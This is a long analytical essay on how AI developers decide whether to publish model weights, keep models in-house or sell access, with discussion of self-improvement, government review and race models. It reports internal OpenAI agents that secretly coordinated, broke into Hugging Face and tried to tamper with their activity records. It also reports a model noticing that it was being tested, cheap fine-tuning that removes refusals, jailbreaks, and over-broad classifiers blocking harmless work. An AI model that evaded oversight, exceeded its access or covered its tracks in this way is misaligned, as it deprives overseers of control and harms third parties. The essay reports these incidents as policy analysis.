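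A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter Meta published on 30 July 2025, he reported "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and called the improvement slow but undeniable. He still wanted to share the benefits as widely as possible, but he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He didn't mention the risk of helping a rival improve its own systems.

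By then Meta had also fallen behind. Llama 4 had disappointed in April 2025, and Zuckerberg was spending heavily on a new research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Outside companies could get the underlying technology only if Meta chose them for a private preview, so Fortune (2026) considered the model even more proprietary than those rivals sold. Meta said in its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), that it hoped to open later versions.

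On 10 August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of small models distilled from Muse Spark, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg wrote in an essay published the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that the new unit was running. He argued, much as he had in 2024, that competitors copy innovations within months, but he now added that even a two-month advantage was "incredibly valuable" because people want the best model available.

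Meta kept its promise on 15 October, when it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). By then it had better models. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without deciding whether to publish the weights, and on 12 October it had launched Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

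Meta's policy in late 2026 is therefore to sell its best model and give away a slightly older one. The older model's licence is also less generous than DeepSeek's, which lets hosts of any size sell access. Llama 3.1's licence also had a limit, but a far higher one. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate agreement.

### Why did Meta change course?

If beliefs about self-improvement had driven these decisions, Meta should have published less as its expectations of self-improvement rose. That fits what Meta did from July 2025 to April 2026, but not what it did in the months that followed. Zuckerberg made his strongest claims about self-improvement in the same essay in which he promised to publish weights again. He wrote that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't let its system direct a substantial share of the lab's compute towards self-improvement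 will inevitably fall behind. When Muse Wonder launched in October, he told the Financial Times that progress would probably feel "quite a bit faster from here", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Meta AI*. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 the same week.

Beliefs about whether AI gains reinforce themselves may still influence which models Meta publishes. In April its staff judged Muse Spark too limited at autonomous research and engineering to do the sustained, creative work that could accelerate AI development beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it. Publishing a model like that would not have added much to rivals' research capacity. If Meta expects Muse Wonder or its successors to do more of that work, it has a reason to withhold them that didn't apply to Llama.

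Competitive position explains the events of autumn 2026 better. A developer that trails the leaders has few sales to lose and little chance of building a compounding lead, so it should publish more than a leader does. In October Wang described Muse Wonder as "competitive with the best models out there" in The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026), and Meta kept the model closed. He had made a similar claim for version 1.3 in September, when Meta was undecided about publishing its weights. Meta did publish the weights of version 1.2, which was no longer close to the frontier.

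Meta also had an unusual opportunity because Western open-weight models trailed Chinese ones. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, finds that if Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, were excluded, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. Meta took first place among American open-weight developers by publishing a model that was no longer its best. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, adds that an open-source commitment gives Meta a political argument for government support and a way to regain momentum after several of its models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

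But competitive position doesn't explain why Muse Spark's weights weren't published in April, since a company that publishes when it is behind should have published them. The model trailed its rivals in several areas then, and solved 65% of a set of hacking challenges on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93%.

Safety is a better explanation for Meta's decision in April. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that, without safeguards, the model probably reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and set up systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users over time. A developer can run such systems only for a model that it hosts, so Meta had a real safety reason not to publish the weights.

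The same reasoning makes the October release harder to explain. Meta (2026) reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1 also reached the "high risk" level before safeguards, now for cyberattacks as well as for chemical and biological weapons. Yet three months later it published the weights of the next version. Meta gave the open model additional safety training and says it met the thresholds for release. This may be enough if the training is hard to undo. If it isn't, competition must have mattered more to Meta than caution.

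No single explanation covers the whole period. Safety and the rebuilding of Meta's research unit probably account for most of Meta's decision to withhold weights in April, and competitive position probably explains what it chose to open in October. The evidence that beliefs about self-improvement influenced these decisions is the weakest, because Zuckerberg expressed those beliefs most strongly just as Meta began to publish weights again.

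### Chinese developers and OpenAI

Chinese companies publish stronger models than American companies do. The Indian Express notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 all beat Meta's Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of how well AI agents complete coding tasks. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 three months before Meta's release, and Zhipu had followed with GLM-5.3 in August.

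These companies don't publish the weights of every model, either. In spring 2026 Alibaba and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released models without their weights. But Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 two months later, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3. The spring releases therefore look more like Meta's practice of opening some models and selling others than the start of a general retreat as models became good enough to sell.

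The complement argument fits Alibaba well, because a free model can attract customers who then rent servers from its large cloud business. It fits Moonshot and Zhipu less well, since they sell access to their models and each free release costs them sales. They probably lose fewer sales than an American company would, though. Many foreign businesses won't send confidential data to a Chinese service, but some will run a Chinese model on their own computers. A developer that is short of chips also can't meet worldwide demand itself, so it gives up little when others host its model.

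A shortage of chips also makes p small. Even if a Chinese developer expects self-improvement to accelerate, keeping a model secret is unlikely to give it a lasting lead over rivals with far more compute, so it would give up little chance of such a lead by publishing the weights. This would change if a Chinese developer reached the frontier with enough chips to stay there. If Moonshot did so and then stopped publishing, that would be much better evidence of belief in a compounding lead than the closed releases of spring 2026 were.

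A company that depends on access fees can still publish the weights of some models. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a better model that it kept closed. Customers who had to keep their data on their own machines could now use an OpenAI model, but those who wanted the company's best model still had to pay for access. Meta did much the same in October 2026, except that it launched its closed model, Muse Wonder, first.

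The revenue a developer loses by publishing a model's weights depends on how far that model trails the best one customers can pay for. If progress accelerates, that gap grows quickly, and the developer can give away a model only a few months old without losing many sales. It may then publish often, while the public falls further behind the developer's in-house models.

### Removing the safeguards

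A language model usually refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to. Anyone with the weights can train it further on a small number of examples in which it complies, and this takes far less computing than the original training. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2 with a single graphics card and a budget of under $200. Afterwards, the largest version they changed, which had 70 billion weights, rarely refused harmful requests.

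A developer should therefore test the model that an attacker could make from the weights, as well as the one it plans to publish. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that even this version stayed below the level the company treats as high risk. Such a test works only if the developer's researchers are at least as good at this kind of training as later attackers, who have more time and may have better methods.

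Supporters of open weights reply that the relevant question is how much a release adds to what attackers already have. Meta's April report contains some data on this. Its staff compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the most difficult steps in making and using such weapons:

| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
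| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did slightly better than Muse Spark on biological threats and equally well on execution. On these tests, publishing Muse Spark would have given an attacker little new help with biological weapons, though somewhat more with chemical ones. But every developer can justify a release this way, and if each publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, the total increase after ten releases can be large.

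Faster progress would undermine this defence, because a developer near the front that published its newest model would add much more at once to what attackers already have. The developer would also have less time to find out what the model can do before a rival releases the next one. Publishing only older models would reduce the first problem, provided others have already published something about as dangerous.

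### Does wide access help defenders?

Zuckerberg's main safety argument is that many people with capable models will protect one another. If only one person had superhuman hacking skills, he wrote, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had them, people would use them to find and fix weaknesses, and all systems would become safer than they are today. He also expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals, and so to get more from the same model. His example was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident in the summer of 2026.

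The argument is strongest for software. A defender can run an open model on private code without sending it to another company and can use it for security work that a closed model might refuse. But even after somebody finds a flaw, it remains dangerous until the people who run the affected systems install the repair. Suppose a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw six months before any open model can, and a hospital takes four months to update its computers. If defenders use the closed model at once, the hospital has two months to spare. If a developer publishes weights that cut the gap to three months, the hospital is exposed for a month.

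If AI progress accelerates, the hospital might still have six months but far more flaws to repair. AI can write the repairs faster, but testing them on medical equipment and finding a safe time to switch the equipment off may take as long as before. Wide access would then help organisations that can update quickly and hurt those that can't. Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can start repairing critical systems before the public gets access. This would help with both open and closed models but matter more for open ones, because the developer can't withdraw them.

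Incidents can also happen when nobody means to misuse a model. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. After such an incident with an open-weight model, the developer could shut down only its own copies.

The argument fits biology less well than software, because giving everybody a capable biology model doesn't protect anyone from a virus the way repaired code protects a computer. Zuckerberg accepts that the risk is different and wants tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused major harm. If harmful cases appear, he writes, Meta should adjust its strategy. That plan is reasonable for a closed model,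 but with an open one the change would affect only later releases, and people could keep using the weights already released. Faster progress makes waiting for harmful cases riskier still, because developers could publish several more capable models before anyone had understood the first case.

Open weights have a clearer advantage for scrutiny. Outsiders can test a closed model if its developer lets them, as the research group Apollo did with Muse Spark. Apollo found that the model remarked on being in a test more often than any other it had examined, which can make safety results less reliable. With the weights, researchers can look inside the model, change parts of it and repeat each other's experiments without asking permission. But what they learn about Muse Spark Open may not apply to Muse Wonder, and if progress speeds up, outsiders will spend more of their time studying models that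 developers have already replaced.

### Who gains power from open weights?

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the most dangerous path is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound. Muse Wonder doesn't quite contradict this, since Meta sells access to it. But customers can lose that access or face a higher price, whereas anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them.

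That independence is valuable, but it doesn't give everyone equal power, because people also need chips to run a model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and one copy fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with a combined terabyte of memory. A person who buys those computers can run one copy at home, while a company with a large data centre can run a great many and set them all to work on one problem.

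At the present pace the difference may be tolerable, since many everyday tasks need only one good assistant and last year's model often does them well enough. If AI systems take over AI research, the number of copies a company can run will determine the size of its research staff, so the owners of the largest data centres will gain most even from weights that everyone has. Zuckerberg proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies committed to the same aim build enough computing power to stay competitive at self-improvement, while devoting the significant majority of it to people's own goals. Publishing weights does nothing to enforce such a promise about how companies will use their chips.

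If AI progress accelerated, open weights would still help smaller developers, because a company with a moderate number of chips could start from a strong model instead of training its own. Several competing projects might then stay close to the leader, which is the balance Zuckerberg wants. People who fear a race would most like to avoid this outcome, since more projects could improve their systems without supervision, and a government that wanted to slow them down would have to reach agreement with all of them. Both effects are probably small for a model months behind the frontier, and would be largest for the models that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has so far chosen not to publish.

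## When does a developer keep its best model to itself?

A developer that sells access to a model keeps the weights private, but rivals can still train on the model's answers or use it for their own research. The developer can prevent this by using the model only in-house, but it then gives up the sales. So far the leading American developers have used new models internally for weeks or months and then sold access to them, usually with some limits.

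### Customers or research?

The same weights can serve customers and do research at the same time, so the two uses compete only for chips, which developers don't have enough of. In Kantrowitz's interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said OpenAI would not have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of what a developer loses by moving chips from customers to research. In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. That would pay for 5.5 times as much computing later, if prices stayed the same. A developer with these figures should therefore give a chip to research only if:

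value of research now > 5.5 × value of the same research later

"Later" might mean a year from now, because new chips take time to arrive. If AI progress is steady, research done now may be worth only 1.5 times as much as research done in a year, and the developer should sell. If each discovery speeds up the next, the developer loses much more by waiting, including everything the early discoveries would have led to. If that makes research now worth ten times as much, the developer should keep the chips for itself. The threshold for keeping them is lower when chips are scarce. If $5.50 buys only two dollars' worth of computing at today's prices, research now has to be worth only twice as much to justify keeping them.

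The need to finance compute pushes developers towards selling access to their best models. Anthropic needs revenue from customers to pay for the computing capacity it has ordered. Google and Meta could afford to hold a model back for longer because they have revenue from other businesses.

A developer can also keep its best model in-house and sell an older one. This frees few chips, since running the older model takes chips too, but it stops rivals from distilling the best model or using it for research. The developer loses sales, and Anthropic could lose many because its customers move quickly to its newest models. A stronger self-improvement loop makes holding back the best model more worthwhile, because that model would then do more to improve a rival's next model as well as the developer's own.

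Customers provide feedback as well as money. Brockman said OpenAI needed to see its models used in the real world to develop them further. Staff also provide feedback, but mostly on programming and research. A company that never sold its best model might improve quickly at AI research and more slowly at the work other people need done.

### What OpenAI does with its models

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, reportedly said in September 2026 that getting AI models to do AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. The report is secondhand. It comes from a social media post that appeared with Naam's essay and summarised what Brown had said on a podcast by The Information.

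Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's o1 model and has since left, describes different priorities. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he says he wanted to do risky fundamental research, which he thinks is no longer possible at a company that puts measures such as user growth first. Both men could be right, because OpenAI could put automated research first and still have little time for ideas that depart from the transformer.

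A developer can also rank research first without believing in a sudden explosion. In another interview, summarised in 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, Brown said that a threefold acceleration of research would already be enormous. He thought the speedup could also be 50% or tenfold, but did not expect research to become 100 times as fast overnight, because experiments have to run one after another and training takes time.

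OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than they did at the start of the year. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median researcher with coding agents was using more than $600 of tokens a day at customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows a median of about $150 in June. Usage jumped in late July, which Willison guesses was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

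Developers' own use of research agents is probably still small compared with their sales. If 2,000 researchers each used an average of $2,000 a day, that would total $4 million a day, while OpenAI's revenue in October was running at about $137 million a day. Experiments and training runs probably take much more compute away from customers than research agents do, though the agents' share is growing quickly.

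The mathematics results of autumn 2026 confirm that OpenAI had a stronger model than the ones it was selling. In October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, Retraction Watch reported. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, using about 130 billion tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $30 per million output tokens, this would cost about $3.9 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue over the same 88 hours. A stronger model may cost several times as much to run, but OpenAI could still do such a run without turning many customers away.

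OpenAI used its model to solve mathematics problems and published the answers, which helps its reputation more than its next training run. These results therefore don't show that it was holding the model back for self-improvement.

### Why do releases take months?

Cloutier and colleagues compare the 218 days between GPT-4's training and its release with the 114 days between the end of Claude Mythos's training and the public release of Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. The delay almost halved, but the average time between new frontier models fell even more, from 213 days to 51. As a result, the delay grew from about one release interval to more than two.

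The 114 days measure how long the public waited for a model about as capable as Mythos Preview, rather than for Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and sold it only to selected partners, at more than twice the price it later charged for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is slightly more capable than Mythos Preview.

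Safety testing accounts for part of such delays. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports several weeks of looking for weaknesses. The company used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

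A developer can shorten this stage by accepting cruder safeguards. Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic launched the model sooner by setting them to catch as much as possible and planning to make them more precise later. In the meantime, the classifiers blocked many harmless requests, so security specialists and biologists got less use out of the model.

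Compute shortages more clearly limit access after launch than delay the launch itself. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscribers' plans only until 22 June unless it had the capacity to extend access, according to maxrave.dev's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, bringing a Mythos-class model to general use*. OpenAI planned to offer a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, but only to some customers until it had more capacity.

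Government action is the cause with the clearest dates. It kept GPT-5.6 from general release for 13 days and took Fable 5 off the market for 19.

Neither company gives competitive secrecy as a reason in its release documents, but neither would gain much by admitting to it, so their behaviour is more informative. A developer that wanted to keep a model for its own research would not hurry to release it once other obstacles were gone. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, a day after Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had lifted its restrictions. Anthropic brought back Fable 5 the day after the export controls ended. Both companies evidently wanted to sell these models as soon as they could.

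That doesn't show what they will do with their newest models. Anthropic had not yet released the three newest models in METR's autumn study. Testing and a shortage of chips could explain this, but Anthropic may also have wanted to use the models for research first.

### Limits on using Claude to build rivals

A developer can also sell a model but try to stop customers from using it to build competing ones. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited this. With Fable 5, the company added classifiers to detect attempts at distillation and work on frontier language models, such as building systems that prepare training data, spread training over many chips, or design the chips. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, and the user sees a notice. Software that connects directly to Fable 5 normally gets a refusal with a reason.

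Anthropic says it is concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", but it is uncertain how serious this risk is. The rule also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company keeps using the model for its own research.

At launch, Anthropic applied the limits to frontier research in secret. Fable 5 would give less effective help instead of switching to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could do this by, for example, changing the user's prompt or altering the model's internal calculations. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A researcher whose experiment failed could not have known whether the idea was bad or Anthropic had weakened the code.

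After two days of protest, Anthropic made the limits visible and apologised. It told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

The visible limits probably don't slow a large rival much. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's best widely available model until Fable 5 came out, and it still answers the flagged questions. OpenAI and Google can use their own models, and smaller developers can use open-weight ones. The limits would matter more if one company's model were far better at AI research than all the others.

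### Should the leader give up its best model?

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested nearly the opposite rule in June, in a thread that Willison quotes. If people want to slow recursive self-improvement, he wrote, the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. "By definition," he argued, "this means the frontier doesn't advance." He added that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power, whereas Anthropic's policy lets the leader advance while holding others back. Howard himself would rather open self-improvement to as many people as possible than slow it, but he thinks a leader who does want to slow it should begin with its own research.

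Howard's rule would make it harder for one company to build a compounding lead. The leader's researchers would have to use an older model or a rival's while competitors used the best one available. The gap would therefore tend to shrink, whereas Anthropic's policy tends to preserve it.

But the frontier could still advance. Suppose company A has a model that scores 100 and company B has one that scores 95. B uses A's model for research and builds one that scores 103. The rule then stops B from using its new model for research, but A can use that model to build one that scores 106. The two companies could keep overtaking each other this way. The rule would slow the frontier only while nobody was close to the leader, and perhaps not for long, because the others could use the leader's model to catch up. With Anthropic and OpenAI almost level in October 2026, it would have slowed progress very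 little.

The rule would also be hard to enforce. Public rankings don't include unreleased models, so a company could avoid the top place by keeping its best model secret, which would make the imbalance worse. An inspector would have to know which models a company has and what its staff do with them. The leader would have less reason to train a better model if everyone else could use it for research and the leader couldn't. Developers with weak safeguards would also get access, which is the risk Anthropic cites for its own policy. A rule that applied to all frontier developers would deal with the leapfrogging, but they would have to agree to it.

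### The government's part

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that directs agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not authorise a licensing requirement.

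Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release that news reports often cite. A model that a developer keeps entirely in-house has no planned release to count back from. The framework therefore lets the government see little of the models that matter most for self-improvement.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a stronger power, export controls, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the ban included the company's own foreign employees, so it also restricted internal deployment. Because Anthropic couldn't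 immediately check every user's nationality, it shut off both models for all customers.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight the company tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the recall removed very little danger. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

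While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its own announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the long-term default, according to Fortune (2026). CAISI then tested the model further. When GPT-5.6 became generally available, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with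 the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Whether this amounts to licensing is disputed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Just Security points out that without a statute, the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system through the order, and expects courts would quickly stop an attempt. But a company that has just seen a rival lose its best product for 19 days has good reason to accept a request, whatever the order's legal force.

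Government review before release also changes the choice between selling a model and using it for research. The developer loses sales during the review, but its staff can usually keep using the model. With a new frontier model every 51 days, a 30-day review takes up more than half the time before the next one. If the interval fell to 25 days, a model could be out of date before customers got it. Developers might then decide that some models were not worth releasing.

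### Reporting on internal use

Keeping a model in-house doesn't make it safe. Chan and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents communicated through a makeshift message board, although they were meant to work on cybersecurity tests separately. They gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security and monitoring.

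Laws on frontier AI only partly cover internal deployment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send summaries of their assessments to the state. It doesn't require them to report how much of their research is done by AI or how fast their models are improving. Chan and colleagues find similar gaps in New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

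They propose that governments consider requiring frontier developers to report three kinds of information to public authorities and independent auditors:

| Purpose | What developers would report |
|---|---|
| Judging whether an intelligence explosion is likely | How far compute, data, slow processes and human-only tasks hold research back; how research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers |
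| Noticing that one has begun | The share of research contributions made by AI; the pace of progress, for example in algorithmic efficiency |
| Checking that people remain in control | How the company decides to widen internal use; how it supervises AI in important research decisions; incidents involving internal systems |

Spending figures would help most with the disagreement over how strong the self-improvement loop is. OpenAI now voluntarily publishes some data and has called for AI companies to be required to disclose their progress on self-improvement to the public. It reports, for example, that its agents do 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work. But this measures only how much work the agents do, and a company could double it by running more agents on less useful tasks. The share of useful results that comes from AI would be more informative, though harder to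 measure.

Confidential reporting would partly answer Anthropic's objection that publishing what drives its progress would help rivals. The public would still have to rely on the judgement of whoever reads the reports, as with METR's study of Anthropic.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before internal deployment, or placing auditors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants. If evaluations were required before internal use, a developer could not avoid scrutiny by keeping its best model to itself, but the evaluations would delay its research as well as its sales. Developers would resist this requirement most if they believed that gains compound, because a month's delay would then set them back the most.

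## How do the two views change competition between developers?

A company that expects gains to compound has reason to hurry even if its lead is tiny. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and one delays its next model by six weeks to improve the safeguards. If capability doubles every six months, the other developer ends up about 1.2 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, it ends up about 2.6 times as capable, and it can use the better model to widen the gap further. Secrecy also becomes more valuable, because any method a rival learns speeds up the rival's research too. Safety work puts a developer at a greater disadvantage, because it takes staff, chips and time away from the research that determines which developer leads.

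If models converge, the same delay costs about six weeks of sales at a higher price. That can be a lot of money, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, but the company can recover with its next model. Over time, developers compete on price, reliability and how many customers they reach. Safety can then help a company sell, because few businesses want an agent that might break into someone else's systems.

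Safety can also help a company hire. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this strategy a "race to the top". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to do the same. Convergence could also weaken safety, because developers have less money for safety research if competition drives prices down to the cost of running the models.

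### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters relative to skipping precautions.

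Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the result is simple:

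leader's safety level = leader's lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

For example, suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability and enmity is 0.5, so its safety level is 0.6. The second team could match the leader's score by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, which would make winning worth 0.3 to it. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also worth 0.3 on average, so it gains nothing by racing. But if the leader raised its safety level to 0.7, the second team could match it with a safety level of 0.4. Winning would then be worth 0.4, more than the 0.35 it would get from losing. The leader therefore stops at 0.6 and accepts a 40% risk of disaster. With enmity at 1, the same lead would allow a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk would be 70%.

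Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, partly because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer behind. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

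In all these cases, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

The two views of AI progress correspond roughly to different levels of enmity. If a lead compounds, losing could leave a company with almost nothing, so enmity is close to 1. If models converge, the loser soon has a similar model, so enmity is much lower. When enmity is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for the leader to take every precaution.

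### How real developers differ

The race model has a single finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, developers release a series of AI models, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone had won. Trailing developers can cause harm too, so the real risk is higher than the race model's formulas imply. But over many rounds, companies can also learn from each other's accidents and respond if a rival breaks a promise, neither of which is possible in the race model.

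Developers' capabilities also aren't independent of each other. Followers learn from the leader's published work and train on its models' outputs, so the leader's advantage depends partly on what it publishes and sells. Safety work doesn't always slow a developer down, since an agent that follows instructions reliably is a better product. The teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas a real developer could underestimate the danger and take more risk than it intended.

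Real developers know their own capabilities and can test rivals' released models but not unreleased ones, so their situation falls between the last two columns of the table. Those columns never differ by more than nine percentage points. The number of teams and the enmity between them have larger effects. The percentages aren't forecasts for any real company.

### Does openness calm a race?

The best argument that openness calms a race is that if everyone can download a model close to the best one, no developer can shut the others out. Developers then have less to fear from losing and less reason to take risks to finish first. Zuckerberg also makes this case for distributing AI widely. OpenAI describes a similar aim but does not release its best models' weights. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI to electricity, which changed ordinary life as access spread,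 although its benefits reached people unevenly.

The opposing argument is that a developer can be careful only if it has time to spare. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If a rival with the same weights had been two weeks behind, Anthropic could have lost first place by waiting until June. Openness can also bring more developers close to the frontier, and they may be less careful than the leader.

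The race model's formula combines these arguments. Openness lowers the leader's safety level by shrinking its lead and raises it by reducing enmity, so openness makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 1, so the leader's safety level is 0.4. If publishing the weights halves the lead and cuts enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.25. If it halves the lead but cuts enmity to 0.3, the safety level rises to 0.67.

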